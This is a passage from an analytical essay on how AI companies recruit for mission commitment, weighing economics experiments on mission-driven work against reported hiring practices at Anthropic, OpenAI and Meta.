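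Students who had offered more money to their favoured candidate worked no harder for him than supporters who had offered none. But for every extra $10 they had offered him, they finished about half a letter less for his rival. If AI staff are similar, a company that selects for fervour gets little extra effort while its staff agree with it, and more resistance when they don't. That resistance could be valuable if the company has strayed from its promises.

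Most employers stir weaker feelings than a presidential election does, and milder causes have produced smaller gains. Mirco Tonin and Michael Vlassopoulos hired more than 300 students to enter bibliographical records and found that linking the job to a charitable donation raised output by 13% on average, according to an article for Philanthropy Impact. In the laboratory experiments in Cassar's *Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives* (2019), some workers' effort generated a donation to a charity they chose, and other workers' effort generated a donation to a charity another participant chose. Both groups worked harder than people whose effort generated no donation. So the workers didn't need to agree exactly with the cause, as long as it was a good one. Cassar also found that participants in the employer's role who didn't care about the mission exploited the motivation of workers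 who did. An AI company's leaders could likewise use their staff's commitment to the mission to save money, even if they don't share that commitment.

Employees of AI companies chose their employer, and choice itself seems to matter. *Mission, Motivation, and the Active Decision to Work for a Social Cause* (2019) reports an experiment with 267 short-term workers in either a commercial job or one with a social purpose. Random assignment to the social job improved performance only among people who already cared about the welfare of others. But workers who had chosen the social job outperformed those assigned to it by about 15%. Choosing may have motivated them, or they may have been better workers to begin with.

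### How much less people will accept

An employer with a good cause may also be able to pay less for the same work. *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) tested this on two online job markets, with workers who didn't know they were in an experiment.

The first test took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for a few cents. A fictitious company asked 434 workers for the lowest payment they would accept for a one-minute job. It then drew a payment at random and gave the job only to people whose minimum was no higher than that, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. Workers asked for an average of 14.0 cents if they had first read about the company's gifts to charity and 15.8 cents if they hadn't. That difference could be due to chance. The effect was much clearer among workers with a perfect approval record, who asked for about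 7 cents more than other workers if they hadn't read the message but less than 1 cent more if they had.

For the second test, a real start-up advertised data-entry work on Elance, a site for freelancers. Some of the 79 bidders read that the company wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment. Their bids averaged $73, 44% below the others' average of $131. With so few bidders, a handful of very high bids can account for much of a gap like this. When Burbano removed the top and bottom 2% of bids and adjusted for the bidders' sex and experience, the gap fell from $58 to $33. The message also mentioned excellent service to customers, so she couldn't attribute the whole effect to social responsibility.

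Burbano's follow-up questions on Mechanical Turk suggest that these workers may have accepted less money because they expected the company to treat them well, rather than to serve a good cause. Workers who took the charity programme as a sign of good treatment asked for less, while those who said it made them feel good showed no clear difference once she accounted for their other answers. These are only correlations. But if she is right, even a selfish applicant will accept less from a company that looks principled, so a modest salary demand is poor evidence of mission commitment. Carla, who joined for the shares, might take a lower salary at a company with a reputation for caution because she expects it to honour her share options.

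### Who answers the advert

A company gains little from paying less if its mission attracts worse workers. To test whether it does, Hedblom, Hickman and List founded a data-entry firm for *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019). They advertised in 12 American cities and sent further details to more than 1,100 people who replied, offering either $11 or $15 an hour. Some versions also included four sentences explaining that the firm did work for charitable clients at cost. Those sentences raised applications by about 25%, and the extra $4 an hour raised them by about 32%.

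The firm then hired some applicants from every group to classify street photographs for ten days. On alternate days it told all of them that the client was a charity. This let Hedblom and colleagues separate the message's effect on who applies from its effect on people already at work. They estimate that people recruited with the message worked faster and more accurately, and that each unit of their output cost roughly 25% less. That estimate relies on a statistical model of how people choose their hours and effort, so it is less certain than the count of applications. They also found that the message and higher pay reinforced each other, which is evidence against the view that a company must choose between attracting people with money and attracting them with a mission.

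### Uganda and Zambia

Two experiments with health workers tested the worry that money or career prospects drive committed people away, and they seem to disagree.

*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) reports an experiment in Uganda with BRAC, a large charity that was recruiting women as health promoters to provide basic health care in their own villages. BRAC pays these women no salary, but they keep a margin on the soap, oil and other goods they sell, so their earnings vary widely. According to an earlier version of the study, in Deserranno's doctoral thesis, *Essays in Development Economics* (2015), recruiters mentioned one of three true figures for monthly earnings, depending on the village: a maximum of 200,000 Ugandan shillings, an average of 30,000 or a minimum of 7,000.

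The highest advertised figure attracted about three applicants per vacancy and the lowest about two, according to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*. But compared with the lowest figure, the highest made women who had volunteered in health care 36% less likely to apply, and women who had never done so three times as likely. The women BRAC hired under the highest figure gave 55% less when invited to donate privately to a health charity, and were 14 percentage points more likely to quit over two years. Some may have quit because they earned less than they had hoped, but when Deserranno accounted for each woman's prosocial motivation, the gap in quitting shrank by 40% and was no longer statistically significant.

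She also ran a separate experiment in other villages to test what women inferred from the advertised earnings. Those who saw the highest figure were 17% more likely than those who saw the lowest to think that health promoters did the job to make money rather than to improve health. J-PAL reports that BRAC has since changed its recruitment to stress volunteering and play down the earnings.

*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (2020) describes an experiment in which Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues helped Zambia's government recruit health workers for remote areas. The recruitment posters promised a path to jobs such as nurse or clinical officer in half of the 48 districts, and a chance to help family and neighbours in the other half. All recruits then trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects, so any later difference in performance should come from who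 had applied, not from what they could expect to gain.

The career posters attracted applicants who were more able on average but less prosocial. Yet the people hired in districts with these posters were more able than those hired elsewhere and just as prosocial. They made 29% more household visits, and the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower in the areas they served.

| | Uganda | Zambia |
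|---|---|---|
| What the adverts varied | Expected earnings | Career prospects or service to the community |
| The employer | A charity new to the villages | The government |
| The work | Health visits and selling goods | Health visits on a salary |
| Who applied under the more rewarding advert | More people, fewer with a record of volunteering | More able people, less prosocial on average |
| Who got the jobs | Less prosocial people, who left sooner | More able people, equally prosocial |

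Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate applicants from recruits. In both countries, the more rewarding advert drew applicants who were less committed on average, but the employers ended up with different kinds of recruits. Ashraf and colleagues offer an explanation for how this can happen.

Suppose a person applies if the job's career value plus her satisfaction from the mission is at least the value of her best alternative. Satisfaction runs from 0 to 3, and abler people have better alternatives. If the career value is 5, the ablest applicant has an alternative worth 8 and applies only because her satisfaction is 3. If the career value rises to 7, the ablest applicant has an alternative worth 10, and her satisfaction must again be 3. But someone whose alternative is worth 6 used to need a satisfaction of at least 1 and now needs none. A panel that picks applicants at random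 will therefore get less committed people than before, while one that picks the ablest will get abler people who are just as committed. The Zambian panels put a lot of weight on ability.

Deserranno attributes the difference to what applicants already knew. Zambians were familiar with the government, and the job was salaried and involved one kind of task. BRAC was new to the Ugandan villages and combined health care with selling, so candidates used the advertised earnings to help them guess which part mattered more. She also suggests that the women she studied may have differed too little in education and income for higher pay to attract much extra talent. The two explanations are compatible, and neither experiment was designed to test one against the other.

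The Zambian result may not hold everywhere. In *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, a set of slides on a later experiment with agricultural workers in Sierra Leone, Voors, Humphreys and colleagues report that financial incentives and community monitoring mattered, but that they have "no good news" on recruitment.

### Good works as an excuse

A mission may also make some people behave worse. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) hired more than 3,000 workers and told some of them about the firm's good works. Shirking was more common among those workers. The proposed explanation is moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done something good allow themselves to do something bad. The workers seem to have taken some credit for their employer's good works.

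Moral licensing could lead an engineer at an AI company to feel so sure of being on the right side that he skips a tedious safety test, though the misconduct in this experiment was petty. Hedblom and colleagues found the opposite effect at their own firm. Staff worked faster and took fewer breaks, with no loss of accuracy, on days when the researchers told them the client was a charity. One possible reason is that the work itself served the charity, so shirking would have harmed the cause. If so, moral licensing would be a greater risk among an AI company's sales staff, who can leave safety to their colleagues, than among its safety researchers.

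### Real and pretended disagreement

In the experiments on mission and pay, people worked alone. Psychologists have separately studied how groups make decisions when each member knows something the others don't.

Suppose three managers must choose between two candidates. All three know the same three strengths of the first candidate. The second has six strengths, but each manager knows only two of them, with no overlap. Each manager therefore prefers the first candidate, although together they know of more strengths in the second. If they start by comparing preferences, they will find that they agree and may never discover their mistake.

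In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a problem of this kind with four candidates. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups whose members started with different favourites succeeded more often, even when all those favourites were wrong. Disagreement made them discuss the case more thoroughly, which brought out facts that only one member knew.

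This is a better reason to employ sceptics than the hope that they will turn out to be right. LeCun could be wrong about large language models and still lead his colleagues to share evidence they would otherwise have kept to themselves. But the groups benefited from disagreeing about the decision they had to make. Believers in AGI can therefore get this benefit by disagreeing about whether to release their next model, but a team that agrees at once about the release doesn't get it by arguing about when AGI will arrive.

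Asking a colleague to argue the other side may be less useful to a company than employing someone who actually disagrees. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared people who really held a minority view with three versions of an assigned devil's advocate. The real dissenters prompted more and better solutions than any of the three. Perhaps people make less effort to answer someone they know will drop her objections when the exercise ends.

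An AI company that assigns a contented employee to argue against a launch shouldn't expect her to do what Ana would do unprompted. Formal safety reviews can still be useful, because colleagues can check a reviewer's findings about a model whether or not she privately wants the launch to go ahead.

Both studies used short discussions in which nobody's career was at stake, and they measured the effects of disagreement once someone had expressed it. They did not test whether an employee with unsold shares and an ambitious manager would express disagreement at all, and the theories of groupthink and yes-men give reasons to doubt it.

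### From envelopes to AI research

In these experiments, people differed in how much they cared about a cause, or in whether their work served it. None of the experiments varied what people believed about the future. The students knew what each candidate stood for, and the Zambian recruits presumably didn't doubt that children in their villages fell ill. The results therefore support hiring for mission commitment much more than hiring for mission belief. They give an AI company a reason to want David, the committed sceptic, but no clear reason to prefer Esther, the committed believer. Nobody has measured how much less effort a sceptic puts into a project that matters only if AGI is near.

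High pay also limits the comparison with AI researchers. In the Zambian example, an able person's application showed her commitment because the career alone was worth less to her than her best alternative. If the career's value rose to 12 and no alternative was worth more than 10, everyone would apply, committed or not. A researcher earning $5 million a year is probably in that position with respect to most jobs outside AI. Her choice would reveal more if she turned down a larger offer from a rival AI company, though Burbano's results suggest that she might just trust the company offering less more than its rival. We also can't assume that a 44% discount on a $131 job would apply to a salary of millions. Scott Stern's study of scientists' pay is closer to the situation of AI researchers, but it isn't a randomised experiment.

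It is harder to say whether very high pay makes an AI company's mission look insincere, as it did for BRAC. Applicants to OpenAI or Anthropic know far more about the company than the Ugandan women knew about BRAC. But these companies have both a social purpose and products to sell, and even insiders disagree about which comes first. A safety researcher who hears a recruiter dwell on the value of the shares could reasonably conclude, as the Ugandan women did, that the mission is insincere. A company that wants to hire her could make the same offer but emphasize something other than the money.

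The work in these experiments also differs from research. When people stuff envelopes or visit households, more effort reliably produces more output, and an employer can count it. In research, much depends on choosing the right problem, and a committed team can work hard on the wrong one. The experiments were also short. Carpenter and Gong observed people for 15 minutes, and Deserranno's study covered two years, while DeepMind's founders spent much longer on an idea most of their peers dismissed. So the experiments don't show whether belief in AGI makes research better or worse.

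I would expect the cost of opposition to carry over best, and it may even be larger in AI.

A manager can see immediately that a student has stuffed no envelopes, but may take months to notice that a researcher has stopped trying. A researcher who objects to the company's direction can also usually find another employer.

An AI company could test the rest on its own applicants by copying the method of Hedblom and colleagues. It would post one neutral advert and send each person who replied one of two descriptions of the same job at the same pay. One would include the claim that AGI is near, and the other would describe only the work and the company's promises about safety. The company would record who applied, what they forecast and what they would give up for the mission. It would then tell all recruits the same things and compare their work and departures over the next few years. This could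 work for engineers, who apply in large numbers, but not for the researchers whom companies compete for most fiercely, who are too few to divide into groups.

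## How companies screen for mission commitment

The experiments gave employers more reason to look for people who care about the mission than for people who share a forecast. But commitment is harder to check in an interview than agreement with a forecast, because most applicants have never had to choose between a mission and money. AI companies so rely on indirect evidence, such as answers to hypothetical questions, stories about past conduct and pledges to give shares away. Anthropic's methods are the best known, because applicants and former staff have described them publicly or to reporters.

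### Anthropic's culture interview

Everyone who applies to Anthropic has a culture interview about values and motives rather than technical skill. Axios reported in August 2026 that an employee nominated for the task conducts it. A former employee said the company suggests questions but doesn't fully script them. That may be why some applicants remember being asked about the stock going to zero after Anthropic abandons its AI ambitions for safety reasons, while others remember a more general question about safety decisions that reduce revenue.

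Both versions of the question test almost only mission commitment. David, who thinks AGI is decades away, could honestly say that he would accept the loss, but Carla, who is sure AGI is near and joined for the shares, could not. Ana would do well because she would be delighted to see the company stop, even though she thinks its release schedule is dangerous. So the question doesn't screen out people who reject the company's strategy, which is an advantage if the company wants to hear from them.

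Asking applicants how they would feel if their stock became worthless is an odd way to find out what they would do. One applicant wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, that they had admitted they wouldn't be happy about it and had talked about doing good while building a lasting business. The interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". Someone can hate losing a fortune and still vote for the decision that destroys it, and arguably shows more commitment than a colleague who would feel nothing because he never expected the shares to be worth much. An anonymous post can't show whether the answer affected the outcome, but if interviewers do mark people down for regret, they are rewarding applicants who hide it.

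Interviewers also ask applicants to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. This is a better question because the answer is about something that happened. An engineer who lost a promotion for reporting a fault in a medical device has put a principle before money, whatever she thinks of AGI. Her story doesn't show that she would do the same for Anthropic's mission, and a new graduate may have no such story.

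Anthropic's questions outside the culture interview come closer to testing whether applicants endorse the company's strategy. On the employer-review site Glassdoor, one applicant reported being asked "Why Anthropic" and what they thought of the company's research papers. A sceptic could answer the second question with an intelligent criticism, though that would help only if the interviewer wanted criticism rather than admiration.

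Accounts differ on when Anthropic began asking the stock question. Two former employees told Axios that it was not previously part of the process, and Fortune (2026) described Anthropic as "now" asking it as its share listing approached. But Axios found posts on Blind indicating that candidates were asked it in 2025. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in a video from about 2024 that the company had held culture interviews "since day one".

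These accounts are compatible if the interview dates from the company's founding and the question was added later. The former employees may have left before 2025, or their colleagues may have asked something similar without telling them, since interviewers didn't have to follow a script. The date is a clue to why Anthropic asks the question. If it first appeared in the summer of 2026, it would look like a reaction to the wealth that the listing was about to create. If interviewers were asking it in 2025, the company was worried about money and motives well before then.

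### The back office and the "cult"

Anthropic gave culture interviews even to applicants for back-office and policy jobs, according to "Inside an AI prophet's secretive visions for humanity's future", a November 2026 Washington Post article quoted at length in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). The Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the company. Its account of the interviews relied on former employees and a copy of the careers page archived in May 2022, so the practice is at least that old. The Post also saw a text message from an Anthropic hiring manager telling an unsuccessful candidate that the conversation was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview".

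The message was presumably a joke, perhaps a kind one to someone who had just missed out on a job. It still shows that a hiring manager knew how the interview would seem to an outsider. We can't tell from it whether the interviewer was looking for belief, commitment or endorsement, because a cult would want all three.

The Post's description of Anthropic suggests that the company does not clearly separate commitment to its mission from agreement with particular beliefs. According to the Post, staff treat three beliefs as obvious: that AI will inevitably supersede humans, that the United States must limit China's AI development, and that Anthropic's model Claude might be conscious. The first is a forecast and the second is a policy, and an applicant could reject both while caring a great deal about the safe arrival of powerful AI.

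Screening back-office staff for their AGI forecasts is hard to justify, because an accountant's daily decisions don't depend on when AGI arrives. A company has a better reason to check her commitment, since she may see confidential plans that a rival would pay for, and she will own shares and so have a stake in any decision that would make them worthless. But the company could test her discretion and honesty without asking about the future of humanity.

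### Whom Amodei says he will not hire

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei described his hiring criteria in a November 2026 conversation with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. According to Gazete Oksijen's *Anthropic CEO'su işe almayacağı 4 insan tipini sıraladı* (2026), a Turkish newspaper article that draws on Business Insider's report, he said that Anthropic turns down technically brilliant candidates who don't fit the team. He said he prefers people with low egos who work well with others and care about the public good. AFP's *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture* (2026) adds that he called the company "very paranoid" about AI safety.

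Only the concern for the public good relates to mission commitment. A low ego is a matter of temperament, and any employer might want it. *The architect behind Claude Code reveals the three things Anthropic looks for* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, also calls it a must. A low ego could encourage or discourage dissent, because someone with little vanity finds it easier to admit a mistake, but also easier to assume that she is the one who is mistaken when everyone else disagrees.

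Amodei had a reason to make Anthropic's culture sound good, since he was talking to investors and JPMorgan was a lead underwriter of the company's share sale. He had the same reason to tell the story, reported in Moneycontrol's *Anthropic News* (2026), that two people who left the company came back within two weeks and apologised. They may have returned because they missed the mission, or because their new jobs were worse.

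Dario Amodei told Dimon that he spends 40 to 50% of his working time on talent and culture. In February he had said he spent "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on culture, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). Part of that work is persuading people who are already at Anthropic. The Post describes essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks to the whole staff, which employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". In a 2022 memo he estimated a 20 to 30% chance that AGI would destroy humanity or permanently stunt it. If Anthropic's staff now agree with him, the interviews may have selected people who already did, or the talks may have convinced them after they joined. Distinguishing the two would require forecasts recorded when staff were hired.

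Despite all this, Amodei reportedly doubts the motives of some people he has hired. The reports rest on anonymous accounts, and some outlets have exaggerated them. *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026) is much milder than its headline, describing only a reported concern that new staff aren't there for the mission. Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles* places the concern in a long series of his remarks about pay and motivation.

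If the reports are right, they count against the culture interview, since all of those newer employees passed it. Anthropic grew from about 940 staff at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by the end of September 2026, according to Gazete Oksijen, so at least four-fifths of the 5,300 joined in between. An interview that depends on the judgement of chosen colleagues is hard to run consistently thousands of times. The interviewers may also come to favour people who sound like them, as Van den Steen's work on shared beliefs would predict.

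### Fixed pay and pledged shares

Anthropic doesn't negotiate pay offers, a source told Axios. The rule probably puts off some people who enjoy bargaining, but it is a weak test of commitment when the fixed offer is very high.

In the summer of 2025, when Meta was making enormous offers to individual researchers, Amodei said on the Big Technology podcast that Anthropic would not raise one person's pay to match, because that would be unfair to equally skilled colleagues. A fixed pay scale also prevents an employer from paying staff less because they are committed. In the motivated-agents model, an employer that can set pay person by person will offer a more committed worker less than a less committed one, because the more committed worker would do the job for less. If Anthropic pays everyone at a given level the same, it can't do this within a level.

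In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Ivan Vendrov (2026) recalls that an Anthropic recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge to donate two-thirds of his equity and mentioned that all the co-founders had done so. This was in the autumn of 2022, when Anthropic had about forty people in its office and Vendrov was choosing between it and a two-month contract at OpenAI. It felt "a bit ambiguous" to him whether the offer depended on his answer, and he said yes. He was writing from memory four years later and gives the gist of conversations, not exact words. His account covers one junior employee and doesn't establish that the company asked everyone.

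A pledge to donate shares can separate committed applicants from others because committed applicants mind giving money away less. Suppose a rival offers an applicant shares worth $0.9 million, while Anthropic offers the same salary and shares worth $1.5 million, of which she would pledge to donate $1 million. If she cares only about her own money, she joins the rival, because she would keep only $0.5 million at Anthropic. If she values each donated dollar half as much as a dollar of her own, the donation is worth $0.5 million to her. Anthropic's offer is then worth $1 million to her in total, so she joins Anthropic.

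In this example, the pledge separates people only while the shares are worth $2.7 million or less. If the applicant expects Anthropic's shares to be worth $6 million, the third that she keeps is worth $2 million, and the selfish applicant signs too. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the listing price, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*. A third of that is more than $13 million. So a pledge that revealed a good deal about an applicant in 2022, when few people could have counted on so much money, would reveal much less about one today. A pledge that the law doesn't enforce also costs nothing on the day someone makes it, so the better test is whether they keep it once the shares are worth selling.

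A pledge to donate shares, even if kept, tests generosity, which isn't quite the same as mission commitment. Suppose an employee has $40 million in shares and has pledged two-thirds. If the company abandons AI for safety reasons and the stock goes to zero, she personally loses about $13 million instead of $40 million, so she has less selfish reason to object. But the charities she chose lose about $27 million. If that money would have gone to preventing malaria, or to AI safety research elsewhere, the pledge gives her an unselfish reason to keep the share price up.

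Amodei wrote in November 2026 that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that after they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. Fore reports that, by Amodei's account, this has often led rivals to look more closely at Anthropic's policies. Telling a rival takes almost no effort, and someone who joined for the shares can do it as easily as anyone else. The request may well improve the industry, but if rivals copy the practice, choosing Anthropic becomes weaker evidence that an applicant cares about it.

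### OpenAI and the other companies

OpenAI once included commitment to its mission in the criteria for its pay grades. In February 2020, the journalist Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review that the company's technical grades set expectations for culture as well as engineering and research. Employees at a lower grade had to understand and internalise the OpenAI Charter. Those at a higher grade had to make sure their team's projects were consistent with it, and those near the top had to uphold and improve it and hold colleagues to it.

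The Charter contains a definition of AGI, a statement of purpose and a promise to help a rival that gets close first, so "internalising" it could mean belief, commitment or endorsement. The difference matters once a raise depends on it. A manager can't see what an employee has internalised and has to judge by what she says, and Prendergast's theory predicts yes-men in that situation. The standard for the highest grades was better because it required employees to hold their colleagues to the Charter, which those colleagues will notice and may resent. On paper, that standard would have rewarded Ana for objecting to a hasty release, provided her managers agreed with her reading of the Charter.

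OpenAI has since rewritten its mission statement and grown much larger than the lab Hao visited. Its later public guide for applicants lists alignment with the company's mission and values as one of several qualities, along with collaboration, communication and openness to feedback, which leaves recruiters a lot of discretion. Brundage's remark about "mission-ignorant" colleagues suggests that many people were hired without thinking much about the mission.

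Much less is publicly known about whether Google DeepMind, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI or the French company Mistral test applicants' motives, and the little that is known concerns what they offer or ask for. While Meta was recruiting for its superintelligence lab in 2025, Zuckerberg told The Information that researchers wanted few people reporting to them and as much computing power as possible. Offering these things attracts people who believe that more computing power will produce results, which is a kind of mission belief, but it doesn't show Meta whether they care what it does with those results. xAI's job adverts have asked for evidence of exceptional work, which tests ability rather than motives.

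These differences between companies may be smaller than they look. Anthropic publicizes its mission, and many of its former employees are willing to talk about it, so reporters cover its job interviews. If a manager at Meta privately preferred candidates who were excited about superintelligence, that preference would not appear on the company's careers page.

### How easily applicants can fake it

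Applicants know what an employer wants to hear, and most adjust their answers. In a 2007 article, the psychologists Julia Levashina and Michael Campion found that more than 90% of undergraduate job candidates faked to some degree in interviews. Between 28% and 75% did so in ways close to outright lying, depending on the type of faking.

The stock question is especially easy to answer insincerely. Anyone who reads the news can now learn the question and guess the preferred answer, and applicants lose nothing by giving it. Suppose that 30 of every 100 applicants are committed to the mission and 90% of them pass the culture interview. Of the other 70, only 20% pass if they answer honestly, but 80% pass if they have prepared a convincing answer.

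| Uncommitted applicants | Committed people who pass | Uncommitted people who pass | Committed share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answer honestly | 27 | 14 | 66% |
| Half have prepared | 27 | 35 | 44% |
| All have prepared | 27 | 56 | 33% |

If applicants answer honestly, the interview raises the committed share from 30% to 66%. If all the uncommitted applicants prepare, it raises the share by only three percentage points, and some of the people it still rejects are just bad at interviews. These figures are invented and are not estimates of Anthropic's actual pass rates. They illustrate how a question can work well for years and then fail once it becomes widely known.

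Axios, citing Bloomberg, reported that some candidates spend thousands of dollars on coaches or on practice interviews run by engineers at leading AI companies. The founder of one preparation company said that spending a few thousand dollars made sense if it raised a salary by $200,000. On those figures, a $3,000 course pays for itself within a year if it raises the chance of getting the job by 1.5 percentage points. Much of this coaching must be technical, but Exponent, another coaching company, publishes a guide to Anthropic's culture and its culture interview. According to the guide, candidates should expect questions about safety, moral conflicts at work and their own mistakes, and a strong candidate has "a real habit of considering downstream risks".

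The same guide warns that interviewers often frame questions negatively, ask what the applicant would now do differently, and may spend several minutes probing one answer. It's easy to invent a moral quandary, but harder to invent the colleague who disagreed, what she said the following week and why the applicant didn't go to her manager first. These follow-up questions should help Anthropic catch more fakers than the stock question does, because the stock scenario is hypothetical and gives an interviewer no past events to ask about. They won't catch someone who has a true story about honesty in an earlier job but doesn't care whether AI goes well.

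Coaching can be legitimate. A committed applicant who freezes under hostile questioning, or who grew up where people don't discuss their feelings with employers, may need practice to show their commitment. If coaching helped only such people, it would make the interview more accurate.

Vendrov's memories show that an early screen let in people who weren't motivated by the mission, even before there was a coaching industry. At lunch, someone said they were all there because they were worried about existential risk (x-risk), meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Vendrov's teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool and wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded and the subject changed. The teammate, who had passed the screen, sounds a lot like Ben.

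Vendrov himself had pledged to give away most of his shares, and by November he was losing motivation. He had expected to help decide how the company would put its models to good use, but found that colleagues had mostly settled on dull commercial uses that would pay for larger models. He also doubted that the company's main approach to alignment would keep working as models grew. No question about money would have revealed that he didn't endorse the company's strategy, and he may not have known it himself until he started work.

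### Decisions that lose money

The best argument for screening is that a company may one day have to make a decision that leaves its staff much poorer. Shortly before Anthropic's first day of trading, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe. A long delay could sharply reduce the share price. Employees who care mainly about that price could fight the decision or leave to continue the same work at a rival.

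Suppose Anthropic can sustain a costly pause only if at least half its staff support it, and that all the committed staff and none of the others do. The pause holds with the honest applicants in the table, because 66% of staff support it, but collapses with fully prepared applicants, because only 33% do. Leaders who expect it to collapse may never announce it. On this view, the culture interview matters most on a few days in the company's history, so whether committed staff write better code in an ordinary week is a poor test of it.

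Amodei wrote that Anthropic has already "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Axios mentions two possible examples. Anthropic refused to give the US military unfettered use of its technology and lost government contracts, and it restricted access to Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking abilities, because of safety concerns. But Axios points out that neither choice clearly cost the company money overall. After the dispute with the military, Anthropic's Claude app topped the US app store charts.

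These cases also don't show that screening affected the outcome. Leaders made the decisions, the share price did not collapse, and no one knows what an unscreened staff would have done. At most, the cases show that a screened staff didn't stop its leaders from turning down some business. The scenario in the interview is far harsher, and nothing like it has happened.

The stock question is also one-sided, because it tests only whether an applicant would go along with her leaders if they gave up money for safety. It's equally important to know what she would do if they wanted to release a model she thought unsafe and the stock was about to triple. Esther might answer the stock question perfectly but go along with the release, because she trusts the company to know best. One former employee told the Post that the attitude at Anthropic is that the company will gain great power and that, "because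 we're doing it responsibly, it's responsible to acquire more power". Staff who think that way would support a pause their leaders announced, but they might not demand one.

The moral-quandary question can test for this second kind of commitment if interviewers look for times the applicant opposed her own side. A company could also ask each applicant which of its decisions she thinks was wrong, and then hire some of the people who answer well. Coaches would soon prepare applicants for this question too, but those applicants would at least have to study the company's mistakes.

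### Legal limits

Screening for beliefs can conflict with employment law, though the questions that applicants have reported seem fairly safe. In California, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have their headquarters, sections 1101 and 1102 of the Labor Code forbid employers to control employees' political activities or steer them by threatening dismissal. In a 1979 case brought by the Gay Law Students Association against a telephone company, the state's Supreme Court held that political activity includes promoting a cause as well as supporting a party. A question about share prices or AGI dates is probably not political in this sense. A company that punished staff for campaigning against AI development, or against limits on China's AI industry, would face more legal risk.

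In Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, the Equality Act 2010 protects job applicants and employees from discrimination over philosophical beliefs. In *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), an appeal tribunal accepted that a belief in man-made climate change and the moral duty to act on it could qualify for protection. It also said that a protected belief must be more than an opinion based on the present state of information. A forecast that AGI will arrive by 2030 looks like such an opinion, so a sceptic rejected for doubting it would probably struggle to win a claim. Someone rejected for a deep conviction that building machines more capable than people is wrong might have a better case.

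## Who joins, who refuses and who leaves

Choosing one employer over another can cost a researcher millions of dollars. How researchers responded to rivals' offers should therefore be better evidence of their motives than what they said in job interviews, where they had no money to lose by their answers. But records of moves and offers leave out everyone who read a company's claims about AGI and never applied.

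### Several offers to one scientist

People who value their work may accept less money to do it, but comparing salaries across jobs is a bad way to find out. The most able people tend to get both the best pay and the most attractive work, so attractive work can look well paid even when everyone doing it could earn more elsewhere. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing the different job offers that each of a group of postdoctoral biologists had received. Only some of the employers would let them follow their own research interests and publish the results.

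In a simple version of the idea, an employer offers a scientist pay of

w = A(1 − dS),

where A is what her ability commands, S is 1 if the job lets her publish and 0 if it doesn't, and d is the discount she accepts for publishing. Take two invented biologists, Priya, who can command $80,000, and Tom, who can command $120,000, and let d be 25%. A job with publishing then pays Priya $60,000 and Tom $90,000. If Tom takes the publishing job and Priya takes the other kind, a salary survey will find that the scientist who publishes earns $10,000 more. Only a comparison of each person's own two offers reveals that both would give up a quarter of their pay.

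Stern did find a discount, which a 1999 version of the study put at about 25%. It remained when he looked only at jobs outside universities, but it depended critically on comparing offers made to the same person.

The biologists accepted lower salaries in exchange for freedom and recognition, rather than for a cause. AI companies often offer less of both than a university does, and Brundage left OpenAI partly over limits on what he could publish. By Stern's logic, a secretive company with an inspiring mission has to pay more because of its secrecy but can pay less because of its mission, and salaries reflect only the net effect. To isolate the mission's effect, an economist would need data on several job offers made to each of many AI researchers, and nobody seems to have published that data.

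### What Meta's money could buy

Meta's offers in the summer of 2025 were large enough to serve as a rough test of staff's belief in their company's mission. Altman said on a podcast that June that Meta was offering OpenAI's staff $100 million signing bonuses. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that the figure was some recruits' total pay, while Wired described it as the first year's pay in larger multi-year deals, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The biggest packages reached $300 million over four years and included compensation for shares that recruits forfeited by leaving, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

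The Information counted two executives and 14 researchers who moved. Most of the researchers came from OpenAI. Fortune (2025) named four of them as Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao, Hongyu Ren and Jiahui Yu, who had led OpenAI's Perception team.

Accepting one of these offers doesn't show that a researcher lacked mission commitment, because the offers were so large. Suppose a researcher expects $15 million a year at OpenAI and Meta offers her $75 million a year. If she accepts, we learn only that she doesn't value OpenAI's other attractions, including its mission, at $60 million a year more than Meta's. A very committed person might also accept, because she could give $50 million a year to AI safety research and reasonably think that this would do more good than her own work at OpenAI.

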